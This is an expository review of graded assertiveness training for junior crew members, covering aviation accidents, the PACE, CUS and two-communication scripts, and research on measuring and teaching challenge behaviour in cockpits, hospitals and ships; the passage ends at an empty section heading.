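# Whether graded assertiveness training changes junior crew members' challenge behavior

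## What counts as a challenge and how training for it is judged

Graded assertiveness training teaches junior members of a crew or team to raise a concern in set steps, each more direct than the last, until the senior person responds. The steps usually begin with a question and can end with a demand to stop or with the junior taking control. Airlines adopted assertiveness training as part of crew resource management (CRM), which trains teams in communication, leadership and decision making. Hospitals, shipping companies, offshore oil operators and nuclear plants later adopted CRM too.

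Graded assertiveness training is meant for juniors who see a senior make a mistake but only hint at it or keep quiet. A challenge is an observable act in which a junior questions, opposes or stops a senior's action. Speaking up is broader and includes voicing any safety concern to someone of equal or higher rank. Researchers have used the term loosely. Kane, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System*, found 294 healthcare articles that mentioned the idea, only 43 of which defined it. Their definition requires a professional to identify a concern and voice it to someone with the power to address it. One quiet remark to a surgeon would meet that definition, but graded assertiveness is mostly about what the junior does after the first remark fails.

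Hints are hard to classify. Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, sorted pilots' remarks to each other about errors by how direct they are. For a storm ahead, "Turn 30° right" is a command, and "That return at 25 miles looks mean" is a hint about an echo on the weather radar. An evaluator has to decide before scoring whether such a hint counts as a challenge, because if it does, many untrained first officers will pass.

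### Two accidents and the training that followed

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault and the cabin crew prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board. About 26 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked the captain what the fuel gauges showed. The answer was five thousand pounds, enough for a little over twenty minutes at the rate the engines were burning it. When the captain planned on another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here," but neither he nor the first officer told the captain to land.

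In *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the main blame on the captain. It also criticized the first officer's "subtle comments" and found that he expressed no direct view until one engine had already stopped. United's operations manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately of any departure from safe practice, but this duty came without any instruction in how to press the point.

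Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport in snow on January 13, 1982, with its engine anti-ice system switched off. Ice had blocked a pressure probe, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer, who was flying, noticed something wrong early in the takeoff roll. He said, "That don't seem right does it?" and then, "Ah, that's not right." The captain answered that it was right and that they had reached 80 knots. The first officer objected again and got no reply. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The casualty figures in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-82-79 through -89* (1982) total 78 deaths.

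The NTSB (1982) found that the first officer had "clearly expressed" his doubt, and that the captain's failure to respond and abandon the takeoff was a direct cause of the crash. But it also found that the first officer's comments "were not assertive" and that firmer ones might have moved the captain to act. The investigators calculated that the aircraft could still have stopped safely from 120 knots, so there was time for firmer comments.

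After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to press airlines for training in flight deck resource management. The request, reproduced in the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, called for participative management training for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else in the cockpit. NASA and the industry held a workshop on the same subject in June 1979, and that November the FAA responded to the NTSB with a bulletin on resource management and communication training, which its inspectors were to urge on the carriers. CRM programs multiplied over the following decade, but in 1982 the NTSB complained that many carriers, including Air Florida, gave such training little or no emphasis. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to break off a troubled approach, the board asked the FAA to require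 role-playing or simulator exercises in assertiveness, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The exercises were also to teach captains a leadership style that supports a first officer who objects, so both recommendations covered captains as well as junior crew.

### Why juniors defer

The authority gradient is the usual name for what holds the junior back. Albright, in *Authority Gradient*, describes it as the perceived or actual difference in power, status or authority between people in a hierarchy. An overbearing captain can steepen it. Foushee, in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), recounts a copilot's report of a captain who ignored repeated reminders about a speed restriction and finally told the copilot to look out of "the damn window." In another report from the same collection, a copilot watched his captain climb through an assigned altitude and mentioned it too softly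 to be heard. The copilot wrote that this captain was very approachable, and blamed his own reluctance on "a bad habit" that he thought many copilots shared.

Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, argued that such reluctance comes from status rather than from a timid personality or a lack of skill in speaking firmly. They drew on status characteristics theory, a sociological theory that people who recognize a difference in status carry it over into their judgments of competence, even at tasks unrelated to the source of the status. To test this in aviation, they gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labeled pilot and the other copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and also on teaching ability, which the researchers had included because it was irrelevant to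 flying. The students were judging people on paper, so the result shows that the bias exists but not how strong it is in a working cockpit. Milanovich and colleagues also point out that a first officer who defers to a captain will be assertive toward someone of lower rank, a pattern that a fixed trait of timidity would not produce.

Fischer's results are consistent with this. She gave 69 captains and 88 first officers from US airlines the same eight written incidents, except that the error was always the other pilot's. Captains mostly wrote commands, while first officers mostly hinted, and hints remained the first officers' most common choice even when the risk was high. In a smaller comparison of matched men and women, rank influenced the choice of strategy but gender did not. Among first officers from three European countries, one group switched mainly to commands when the risk rose, so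 at least those pilots were able to give commands but saved them for emergencies.

What a course can achieve depends on which explanation is right. If juniors are timid, a few days of training will change little, and airlines would do better to select different people. If they lack skill, training should help, because practice builds skill and a junior who has learned the phrases should be able to use them with any captain. If the cause is their lower status, they can already speak firmly but have reasons not to. Milanovich and colleagues therefore expected assertiveness training on its own to have a limited and sometimes harmful effect, because a senior may hear firm speech from a low-status colleague as a breach of the relationship and miss the information in it. They cite a case in which it increased hostility. If the status explanation is right, a course should work better when it also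 changes what a challenge means to the person who receives it, for instance by training captains to expect one or by making escalation a duty under the rules.

The evidence is stronger against timidity than against lack of skill as an explanation for why junior crew members don't challenge captains. A first officer may easily give orders to a subordinate and still not know how to word a challenge that is firm enough for a captain to notice and respectful enough to use.

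### From noticing an error to changing the action

A challenge succeeds only if several steps happen in order. The script that a course teaches, meaning its fixed wording and sequence, is much more relevant to some of these steps than to others.

| Link in the chain | How it can fail | What a script contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Attention is on something else | Nothing |
| Judge it wrong | The junior assumes the senior knows better | Little, though an opening question requires less certainty than an objection |
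| Decide to speak | The junior fears embarrassment or reprisal | Some help, if the organization has made speaking a duty |
| Say it clearly | The concern comes out as a hint | Its main contribution: wording and escalation |
| Be heard | The senior ignores or rejects the concern | A prepared next step, but no control over the reply |
| Change the action | The senior agrees too late or does nothing | Nothing, unless the rule lets the junior take over |

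The first two links are easy to overlook because the error looks obvious after an accident. The NTSB could not tell which link had failed at Portland. It found that the two junior officers had failed "either to fully comprehend" how critical the fuel state was or to communicate their concern successfully. Assertiveness training would have helped only with the second problem.

Rank can also affect a junior's judgment before the question of speaking up arises. Milanovich and colleagues argue that junior pilots may discount what they see because they believe the captain has superior expertise. In the *Hierarchy in the cockpit* experiment, student pilots near the end of their training made a series of decisions to land or abort, either alone or paired with a captain who almost always chose to land. The captain's presence alone affected their decisions. A junior whose judgment has moved toward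 the captain's has no objection left to voice, and a script cannot supply one. A review summarized by the Flight Safety Foundation includes a 1998 finding that monitoring pilots were more assertive about an outside threat than about a situation in which they might have to challenge the flying pilot's error. Practice scenarios built around bad weather or failing equipment may therefore overstate how readily trainees would challenge another pilot's error.

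A hypothetical example shows how much the other links matter. Suppose that each of the five links apart from clear speech holds 80 percent of the time when the one before it has held, and that juniors speak clearly half the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 16 percent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself five times, then by 0.5). If training raises clear speech from 50 to 90 percent, success rises to about 29 percent, which is a large improvement but still leaves most errors uncorrected.

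In the Air Florida case, the fifth link failed. The first officer noticed the problem, judged it correctly and spoke three times within seconds, but the captain dismissed him. Graded steps are meant for this situation, because each rejection prompts a stronger statement. A takeover clause is the part of a rule that says when the junior may or must take control or stop the work. It removes the need for the senior's agreement, but the junior must still be willing to use it. In a 1971 simulator study that Foushee describes, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during final approach in poor visibility. About a quarter of the flights "hit the ground" because the first officer did not take control.

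### Four levels of evidence

Evaluators commonly sort the results of training into four levels, following D. L. Kirkpatrick's framework. Applied to graded assertiveness, with one possible measure for each, they are:

1. Reactions: what trainees thought of the course, for example their rating of its usefulness on a feedback form.
2. Learning: what they know, believe or feel able to do afterward. This level includes attitudes and confidence, and a typical measure is agreement, before and after the course, with the statement that juniors should question a captain's decisions.
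3. Behavior: what they do, such as whether a trainee opposes a planned error by a confederate, an actor playing the senior.
4. Outcomes: what changes for the organization and the people in its care, such as the yearly rate of accidents or of patients harmed.

A good result at one level does not guarantee one at the next. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) applied the four levels to 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation and other industries. Trainees generally liked the training, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed, and the review could not establish whether it had improved safety. The courses taught much more than assertiveness, so the review does not show what a graded script does by itself. Airline programs were popular from the start, but in 1984 Foushee complained of a "dearth of research" on their effects. Helmreich (1990), in a talk first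 given in 1989, said that the money and time going into CRM made it look proven, though he considered its effectiveness an open question. Effectiveness is hard to establish partly because airline accidents, a fourth-level measure, are so rare that they make what Foushee called "terrible research criteria."

Evidence at the third level can also mislead, because researchers may ask people what they would do, ask them what they did, or watch them. Fischer's study asked pilots what they would do, so it measured intention. Each written incident described the problem and stated the goal, such as keeping the aircraft out of an area of storms. The pilots did not have to notice the problem or decide whether it was serious enough to mention, so their answers are evidence of how they would word a challenge, but hardly any evidence of whether they would have made one.

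Self-reported behavior comes closer to events, and it can reveal motives that no observer would see, as with the copilot and his approachable captain. But people can report only the occasions they recognized and remember, and they may misjudge how they came across. Foushee mentions an airline program that filmed crews in a simulator and showed them the tape, and some of the pilots were surprised by their own behavior. This evidence is anecdotal, but a similar misjudgment could lead a junior crew member to report a hint as a warning.

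Observation avoids both problems, but in a narrower setting. The 1971 study observed first officers failing to act, which few of them would presumably have predicted on a questionnaire. Intention and confidence should therefore be classed as learning, however precisely the questionnaire describes the act. A course that raises them may lead juniors to challenge a captain, or may only lead them to expect that they would. Simulator evidence is also limited, because pilots know that nobody will die and may suspect that the exercise contains a trap. A challenge there is evidence of what trainees can do, but weaker evidence of what they will do at work.

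## Choosing the words and the point at which the junior acts

In a simulator experiment that United Airlines ran in 1971, some first officers let the aircraft hit the ground. They had trouble seeing that anything was wrong because their captains still looked well. According to the NTSB's summary, quoted in Norman's *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize the captain's condition and correct the situation. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it would lose about 350 feet in 30 seconds and 2,800 feet in four minutes.

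### The two-communication rule

United's two-communication rule is a test for subtle incapacitation, a partial loss of function in which a pilot looks normal but thinks less clearly, for seconds or minutes. According to *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a series of 81 simulated incapacitations had shown that pilots needed a way to detect the subtle kind before it became dangerous. Pope (1988), in *Order in the Cockpit*, gives United's wording. Crew members should have a "high index of suspicion" in either of two cases:

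- A colleague does not respond appropriately to two verbal communications.
- A colleague does not respond to even one communication about a significant deviation from standard procedure or the standard flight profile.

Despite the rule's name, one unanswered remark is enough once the aircraft is well off its path.

How strongly silence suggests that something is wrong with the captain depends on how often that captain normally answers. If each answer is independent of the last, a captain who answers 99 percent of remarks when well will ignore two in a row only once in 10,000 pairs, so two silences are strong evidence of trouble. They are almost no evidence if the captain normally answers one remark in five, because that captain will ignore two in a row 64 percent of the time.

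The captain of a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 rarely acknowledged a call. He was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman writes that the captain was unconscious during the landing and probably dead from a heart attack. The NTSB concluded that his silence probably would not have alerted the first officer, although the steep descent and high speed should have. An airline that adopts the two-communication rule therefore also has to require captains to answer. Another reason to require answers is that, in NASA research Pope cites, crews that acknowledged each other's remarks more often made fewer errors, though good crews may simply do both.

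### The takeover clause

United's rule specifies when a first officer should be suspicious but not what to do next. Pope reports that most flight managers added a takeover clause, under which the pilot not flying "will assume command and control of the aircraft" when the flight's safety is about to suffer.

Pope imagines two outcomes when a first officer follows this clause during an approach. In one, the captain lets go of the controls, watches a good landing and congratulates the first officer. In the other, the captain comes round as the first officer grabs the controls. He remembers that the instruments were in order before his lapse, but he doesn't remember the two questions. Both pilots are then holding the controls while the plane is close to the ground. Pope expects one of them to back away if both have practiced the situation in a simulator, but he isn't certain.

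In *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (1990), Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, described the same gap from the copilot's side. When a captain takes over and says "I've got it," he wrote, everyone understands, but copilots had no universally accepted procedure for taking over from a captain. He wanted a phrase as unmistakable as a fighter pilot's call to a leader to turn hard at once. He also set out a sequence for the junior to learn: detect the anomaly, describe it, assess the threat, choose from a hierarchy of interventions, begin to intervene and, finally, assume command. He thought crews had to rehearse all of this because improvisation would fail them.

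The clause causes more trouble when the captain is healthy. A captain may leave the assigned course for a good reason and not mention it, or may make an error and refuse to admit it. Pope warns that if the rule then obliges the first officer to seize the controls, an argument can turn into a physical fight. Flight managers therefore separated these deviations from incapacitation and gave them a softer clause, under which the pilot not flying "shall be prepared to assume command." The first officer may then ask more questions, or act as if taking control without doing so.

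The softer wording avoids a struggle over the controls, but it leaves the decision to the junior, whom the authority gradient already holds back. On First Air Flight 6560, which hit a hill in Arctic Canada in 2011, the first officer warned the captain repeatedly but did not take control. The softer wording is also hard to test. An examiner can see whether a trainee took control below a set height, but a trainee who did nothing can still claim to have been "prepared" to.

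An older American Airlines rule had no takeover clause. The airline's manual, which Besco quotes, made first officers responsible for telling the captain immediately if they believed the aircraft was in jeopardy, however often the captain ignored them. The captain could disregard the advice but not forbid it. Besco valued the rule because it protected first officers from reprisal, but it gave them no recourse if the captain heard the advice and carried on.

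### How a medical rule became a rule about disagreement

Pope's other scenario takes place in cruise. A captain who has been flying precisely turns 20 degrees off course and climbs 700 feet without a word. The junior pilot asks, "Are you all right, sir?" and the captain replies, "Of course!" with a sneer. The junior pilot rules out incapacitation, and the aircraft begins another shallow bank.

The question was poor because it was about the captain's health. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* notes that a subtly incapacitated pilot may not know anything is wrong, and such a pilot will probably answer the same way as a healthy one. The junior pilot's next question, whether the captain knew he was off course and off altitude, was better. A fit captain can explain or correct the deviation, and Pope expected either response to restore communication. He thought crews should use the rule this way, to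 check any unexplained deviation, and that a well-trained crew would never need the second communication.

The two versions of the rule differ on whether a captain who has deviated can satisfy it by saying "I'm fine." In Pope's version, the captain arouses suspicion by not responding, so any reply is enough. The ICAO chapter requires the captain to respond "appropriately," and "I'm fine" does not qualify if the captain stays off course. The ICAO wording is better for training, provided that the course defines "appropriately." A workable definition is that the captain either corrects the deviation or gives a reason for it that the junior can check.

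*Flight Crew Incapacitation* also extends the medical idea toward disagreement with a category called cognitive incapacitation, which covers a pilot who may be "obstinate, while physically able and vocally responsive." In one report in this part of the chapter, a captain twice descended through his assigned altitude, by 400 and 500 feet, and corrected slowly although the first officer had made every required call and added warnings. A first officer in that position can't tell whether the captain is ill, exhausted or stubborn. The rule's practical advantage is that the first officer can apply it without knowing the cause, because the danger to the aircraft is the same.

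The evidence for the medical rule applies less clearly to a captain who is awake and insists on being right. In a British airline's 1984 study, instructors simulated about 800 subtle incapacitations at critical moments with no other major failure, and only one in 400 ended in a simulator crash, compared with one in four in United's experiment. The British pilots may have been expecting the test, and the first officers were taking over from someone who could not fly. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* concludes that training has been highly effective against physical incapacitation but seems less effective against mental incapacitation, which is closer to the case of the insistent captain.

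The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches hospital workers the two-challenge rule, under which a junior who gets no adequate answer to two challenges must take stronger action. Its *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* describes the rule as a way to manage conflict between colleagues who perceive a situation differently. AHRQ says aviation experts devised it for momentary lapses by otherwise excellent decision makers, and does not mention incapacitation. A hospital worker who has voiced a concern at least twice and still finds the outcome unacceptable goes to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command. Anyone who discovers an essential safety breach may also "stop the line," or halt the procedure at once. AHRQ advises keeping the two-challenge rule for cases with a high risk of harm.

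Taking a disagreement to a supervisor makes sense because the senior may be right. In AHRQ's example, an aide tells a dietary worker that a patient who has just had a tooth out needs soft food. The worker points to a menu card marked "regular diet," the aide explains about the dentist, and the worker takes the tray to his supervisor. The dispute delays the patient's dinner by a few minutes, and the food gets cold. A surgical team may have less time than that, and two pilots on final approach don't have time to consult a supervisor or a supervisor there to consult.

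### PACE, CUS and advocacy-inquiry

The two-communication rule fixes when to act but supplies no words. Several scripts do the opposite.

PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. The Nautical Institute's *The PACE model and assertiveness* illustrates the steps with a ship's chief officer who has told the bosun to clean an empty freshwater tank. The third officer probes by asking why the bosun should go in before anyone has tested the air. The chief officer says that the tank held only water. The third officer then alerts him that there may be too little oxygen to breathe, and the chief officer replies that the tank has been open for 12 hours and that time is short. The third officer challenges him by citing the procedure, which forbids entry before a test and a completed checklist. When this also fails, the third officer says that he will call the master. The Nautical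 Institute has replaced "emergency action" with "escalate," so its last step is an appeal to higher authority. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* (Pollard, Jeffreys and colleagues, 2021) keeps "emergency action" in its version for junior doctors. Two organizations can therefore both teach PACE but disagree about whether the junior ever acts alone.

The first step is often enough. The shipping news site gCaptain recounts how a harbor pilot ordered starboard rudder where the channel turned to port. The third officer pointed out the channel's direction and asked the pilot why he was using starboard rudder. The pilot looked, reversed the order and thanked him.

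The three CUS phrases, "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue," act as signal words. AHRQ, in *Tool: CUS*, compares them to "danger" and "caution" on a sign, which catch attention because everyone knows what they mean. Seniors therefore have to learn the phrases too, because a surgeon who has never heard of CUS may take "I'm uncomfortable" as a remark about the nurse's feelings.

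Like the versions of PACE, the versions of CUS differ in the last step of escalation. AHRQ tells the speaker to notify a supervisor if nobody acknowledges the safety issue. In the American Hospital Association's *CUS*, the speaker adds to the third phrase that they need to stop the line. Pollard and colleagues list a variant, CUSS, with "stop" as a fourth step. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) recommends CUS alongside a related script, ARCC, in which the speaker asks a question, requests a change, states a concern and then uses the chain of command.

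Another limitation of CUS is that a nurse can say all three phrases without telling the surgeon what to do. The course in *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes between doctors and nurses?* addressed this by teaching the phrases within a five-step model: get the person's attention, express concern, state the problem, propose an action and reach a decision. The last two steps require the senior to accept or refuse the proposed action.

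Advocacy-inquiry is a way to structure a single challenge and has no steps for escalation. The junior states an observation and an opinion (the advocacy), then asks about the senior's reasoning (the inquiry), as in "The pressure is falling and I think he's bleeding. What do you make of it?" It suits a real difference of opinion because the junior commits to a view and may still learn why it is wrong. *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up* lists it alongside the two-challenge rule as a useful framework for anesthesia trainees. The two work well together because the rule sets the number of challenges, which advocacy-inquiry leaves open.

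| Script | What the junior says | When to move up | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-communication rule | Any clear remark, with no set wording | After two inadequate responses, or one silence about a significant deviation | Action, where the airline has added a takeover clause |
| PACE, with emergency action | A question, a warning, then an objection or alternative | When the reply leaves the problem unsolved | Action |
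| PACE, with escalation | The same | The same | Speech, to a higher authority |
| CUS | Concern, discomfort, safety issue | When the previous phrase has not worked | Speech to a supervisor, or stopping the work, depending on the version |
| Advocacy-inquiry | An observation, an opinion and a question | No rule of its own | Speech |

PACE and CUS are both vague about when to escalate. An instruction to escalate "if that doesn't work" leaves the junior to decide how long to wait and whether a grunt counts as an answer, and a junior who is reluctant to offend will wait too long. Fixing the number of challenges, as the two-challenge rule does, removes some of this discretion, and tying escalation to an instrument limit removes more.

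A script that ends in speech also gives the junior no next step if the senior doesn't respond. In a report in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CALLBACK*, an airliner began rolling backward while a member of the ground crew was still connected to it by a headset. The first officer looked the captain in the eye and told him several times to stop, then said that it was an emergency and they had to stop now. The captain did not respond. None of these scripts has stronger wording than that, so the first officer could only escalate by acting.

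The origins of the scripts are uncertain. In *Graded Assertiveness Training Models*, MrBrico (2010), an anonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, credits Besco with the original four-step PACE and mentions a Qantas variant that grew from four steps to five. gCaptain traces PACE to medicine, where nurses needed a way to question doctors. The forum is a weak source, but its version is more plausible because Besco's 1990 article called for a rehearsed hierarchy of interventions that ended with the copilot in command, although it does not use the four PACE words. CUS is now part of TeamSTEPPS, AHRQ's teamwork course, and MrBrico believed that some airlines taught it too. Advocacy-inquiry comes from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's work on how people in organizations learn.

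Pilots who answered MrBrico were mostly scornful. One expected to be wondering what the E stood for while the other pilot flew into a mountain. Another thought graded assertiveness was useful mainly for being heard on the cockpit voice recorder after an accident. They had a point about time and memory, because a six-step ladder is harder to recall under stress than a three-step one, and a junior who believes every step is compulsory may run out of time before reaching the last.

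### What pilots write and what they rate as effective

Fischer's research with Judith Orasanu of NASA bears on the wording of the middle steps. They gave written incidents to 157 pilots at three airlines, and American first officers mostly hinted, even at high risk. *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) reports that captains' commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of their requests as risk increased. First officers' crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now," rose only from 4 to 16 percent. According to Fischer, first officers' direct requests, which also include commands and suggestions such as "Let's go around the weather," rose from 24 to 47 percent of all their requests.

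Even when the risk was high, American first officers hinted more if the captain's mistake was embarrassing than if it would embarrass him less. A captain who has made a serious error of skill may therefore get a less direct warning, despite the danger.

Researchers gave the same incidents to 376 pilots in three European countries. The gap between captains and first officers was narrower there, and first officers gave commands more often than American first officers did. Under high risk, one national group switched mainly to commands, one followed the American pattern, and one kept hinting. An airline that buys a script from abroad should first find out how its own first officers talk.

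In a further study, 63 pilots at an American airline imagined they had made a mistake and rated different ways of being told about it. Captains believed the remarks came from first officers, and first officers believed they came from captains. Both groups rated crew obligation statements above commands, even at high risk. They also rated remarks higher when they included a reason, and judged them as direct as those without one, so adding a reason did not seem to soften the message. These results favor saying "We're too low, we need to climb" over "Climb!"

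Captains also rated hints from first officers well, which seems to contradict the case for graded assertiveness. One reason is that many of the hints were pointed. "I show you 15 knots slow" contains no request, but a captain who accepts it knows what to do. Another is that Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate," so a blunt command was rated lower for being rude even if it would have worked. Captains may also like hints without acting on them. Fischer cites an analysis of crew conversation by Charlotte Linde, who found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect.

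Neither the ratings nor the written answers measure behavior in flight. The answers also came from volunteers. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication* reports that pilots returned 161 of the 1,000 booklets sent to the American airlines. The largest gap for a course designer is that the studies covered only the first thing a pilot would say. Fischer and Orasanu write that they do not know what first officers would do if this failed, which is when the upper steps of every script begin. The results support a specific hint as a reasonable opening and an obligation statement with a reason as a middle step, but they do not show when to stop talking and act.

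### Two dots below the glide slope

Pope's silent captain on final approach makes a good test of the scripts. The glide slope is a radio beam that marks the correct descent to the runway, and the cockpit display shows in dots how far the aircraft is above or below it. In the Cape Cod case, one dot low meant about 50 feet, and the same dot is worth less height closer to the runway. Suppose that the captain is flying in cloud, 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 700 feet a minute. The display shows two dots low. The captain looks normal, makes no correction and has said nothing. In PACE, the first officer would go through these steps:

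1. Probe: "Captain, do you see we're two dots low?" The question concerns the aircraft and not the captain's health, so "I'm fine" would not answer it.
2. Alert: "We're two dots low and still sinking. We'll hit the ground short of the runway."
3. Challenge: "We're too low, we need to go around." To go around is to break off the approach and climb away. This is an obligation statement with a reason, and it names the action.
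4. Emergency action: "I have control." The first officer takes the controls, adds power and climbs.

If each spoken step takes five seconds, including the wait for an answer, the first officer takes control after 15 seconds and 175 feet of descent, at about 825 feet, which leaves room to recover. Starting from 300 feet, the same steps would end at 125 feet with the aircraft still descending, so a first officer who notices the problem that late should begin with the challenge or take control immediately. Training should state that juniors may skip steps and specify the heights at which they must.

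With CUS, the first officer would say, "I'm concerned, we're two dots low," then "I'm uncomfortable continuing this descent," and then "This is a safety issue, we need to go around." The words "we need to go around" are an addition, because the CUS script names no action. AHRQ's next step, notifying a supervisor, is useless here, and stopping the line can only mean taking control, so an airline that adopts CUS has to add an instruction to take control. With advocacy-inquiry, the first officer would say, "I see two dots low and I think we'll land short. What are you seeing?" This works very well for a captain who has misread the display or knows that it is faulty, but the method has no next step if the captain is unconscious and doesn't answer.

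The two-communication rule would change the timing of all three. Two dots low is a significant deviation, so the first unanswered remark is enough to suspect incapacitation. Under the strict takeover clause, the first officer could then skip the alert and the challenge, which are meant to persuade someone who is listening. A script that treats silence and refusal the same way will be too slow for silence or too abrupt for refusal.

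Suppose instead that the captain answers the probe with "I'm fine," and the display still shows two dots. Pope's wording treats the reply as ending the suspicion, but under the ICAO wording it counts as an inappropriate response, and the first officer moves to the alert. The captain is evidently conscious, so the alert and the challenge now have a purpose. If he gives a reason, such as a faulty glide slope signal, the first officer can check it against the altimeter and the distance to the runway. If he gives none and keeps descending, the softened clause lets the first officer keep asking questions until the aircraft hits the ground. A fixed limit is safer. If the aircraft is two dots low with no correction below a height the airline has published in advance, the first officer takes control, whatever the captain has said.

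The captain may also say "Correcting" and raise the nose. The first officer should then watch the display, because a captain can agree and still do too little. If the aircraft is still two dots low several seconds later, the first officer should move to the challenge instead of probing again.

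## Teaching the script and testing it in simulation

A first officer can memorize the four PACE steps in a few minutes, but using the third step on a captain who has just dismissed the second is much harder. Courses therefore follow the explanation with rehearsal, often in a simulator where a confederate plays the senior crew member. Researchers also test courses this way, because they can plan an error and count the trainees who challenge it.

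### A session from start to finish

A full session starts with an explanation and a demonstration, moves on to role-play and a simulated error, and ends with a debriefing and another attempt. Published courses differ in how long they spend on each part, and some leave parts out.

The explanation covers why juniors stay silent, the wording of the script and when to escalate. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (Hur, Choi and Jung, 2025) describes a 200-minute course for newly hired nurses in South Korea that spent 40 minutes on this part. The nurses learned the two-challenge rule and the CUS phrases. For ordinary messages, they learned to report on a patient in a fixed order and to repeat a message back to confirm it. If the organization has a takeover clause, the instructor should explain it and its limits here, because trainees are unlikely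 to rehearse a step that they think would get them disciplined.

Trainers model the behavior by acting out a scene or showing one on video. *APSF Workshop Engages Audience in Communication Skills and Drills* (Cooper, Caplan and Gaba, 2013) describes a workshop for anesthesia professionals that opened with an acted scene between a surgeon and an anesthesiologist, followed by drills in speaking up. Assertiveness courses commonly show a failed attempt as well as a good one. Trainees can hear how a hint differs from a challenge if they watch a nurse ask "Is that the usual site?" while the doctor carries on, and then watch the nurse name the error and ask for the doctor's reasoning.

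Trainees next practice the script on each other. One plays the senior and is told to dismiss the first remark, while the other plays the junior and can restart a sentence without embarrassment. In a group, however, trainees can easily avoid taking part. Jeong and Kim (2025) note in *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety* that dominant participants tend to overshadow the others in team simulations, which was one reason they had nursing students practice alone in virtual reality. Instructors who work with groups have to make sure that everyone takes a turn as the junior.

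The simulated error takes more preparation. *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy* (Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which a nursing student looks after a mannequin representing a patient with heart failure, gives it one medicine by mouth and then has to inject another into a muscle. A trained actor playing a senior nurse tells the student the wrong place to inject. If the student challenges her twice, the nurse corrects the error, lets the student review the technique and leaves the room.

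The error has to be one that trainees can recognize, because otherwise their silence may only mean that they didn't know it was an error. Da Silva and colleagues checked what the students had covered in earlier courses and sent all of them reading on injection technique. The actor also needs fixed replies, because giving in sooner to trainees who look upset would make the test easier for them than for the others.

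Da Silva's students could also learn from how the scene ends that persistence works and that two challenges are enough. A senior at work may reject both, so a course that teaches the later steps needs a confederate who keeps refusing after the second challenge. It also needs one who stays silent, because trainees need to respond faster to a silent captain than to one who argues.

In Da Silva's debriefing, the educator asked each student questions such as "How do you think you handled the conflict with the nurse?" The educator also used advocacy-inquiry, so the students experienced having the technique used on them. An instructor might say, "You stopped after her first answer, and I thought you still had doubts. What was going through your mind?" The reply can show whether the student thought the nurse was right or knew she was wrong and was afraid to say so, which call for different help.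 Hur and colleagues made each debriefing twice as long as the exercise before it, with 30 minutes of discussion after the 15-minute final scenario.

When training includes several scenarios, the later ones are usually harder. The nurses in Hur's study began with patients in mild discomfort and practiced only the routine messages. They used the two-challenge rule when a patient became severely short of breath, and added CUS when another lost consciousness. Jeong and Kim's students worked through ten scenarios of about five minutes each, from easy to difficult, and saw a rating of their nursing performance after each one.

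### Lecture, demonstration and practice

Practice and feedback make a course more expensive than a lecture. In *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (1996), Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker tested whether practice and feedback were necessary. They compared training aimed at attitudes with training aimed at skills in an experiment with 60 college students. Both improved the students' attitudes toward assertiveness in a team, but practice and feedback were essential for changing behavior. Lectures and demonstrations may therefore convince junior crew members that they should challenge a captain without making them more likely to do it.

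This is the clearest evidence that a course can produce learning, the second of Kirkpatrick's levels, without changing behavior, the third. The result applies to practice and feedback together, so it isn't evidence that role-play would help much without an instructor's feedback. College students also have no careers to protect, and the gain from practice could be smaller for people who do.

According to a summary of the paper, the researchers counted a wide range of acts as assertive, including giving a teammate feedback, raising possible problems, stating an opinion and sticking to it, proposing solutions, taking action, and offering or requesting help. Only some of these involve opposing a senior, so a student could improve on this measure by asking for help more often.

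Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker also ran two studies on how to measure assertiveness. Among 149 college students, two dimensions of assertiveness, directiveness and independence, were related to performance on a team decision task, while standing up for one's own interests and being socially assertive had little relation to it. Among 225 business students, the agreement between self-reports and teammates' ratings depended on whether the questions concerned personal relationships, strangers or work. A general assertiveness questionnaire is therefore a poor test of a course for juniors, because someone can be assertive with a waiter and still defer to a surgeon.

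Despite this evidence, lectures are still used for practical reasons. Smith-Jentsch and her coauthors mention their low cost and the shortage of instructors who are skilled and comfortable enough to run role-plays and give feedback. If a hospital buys a practice-based course but has a nervous instructor read out the slides, trainees in effect get a lecture.

### What trainees did when an actor made an error

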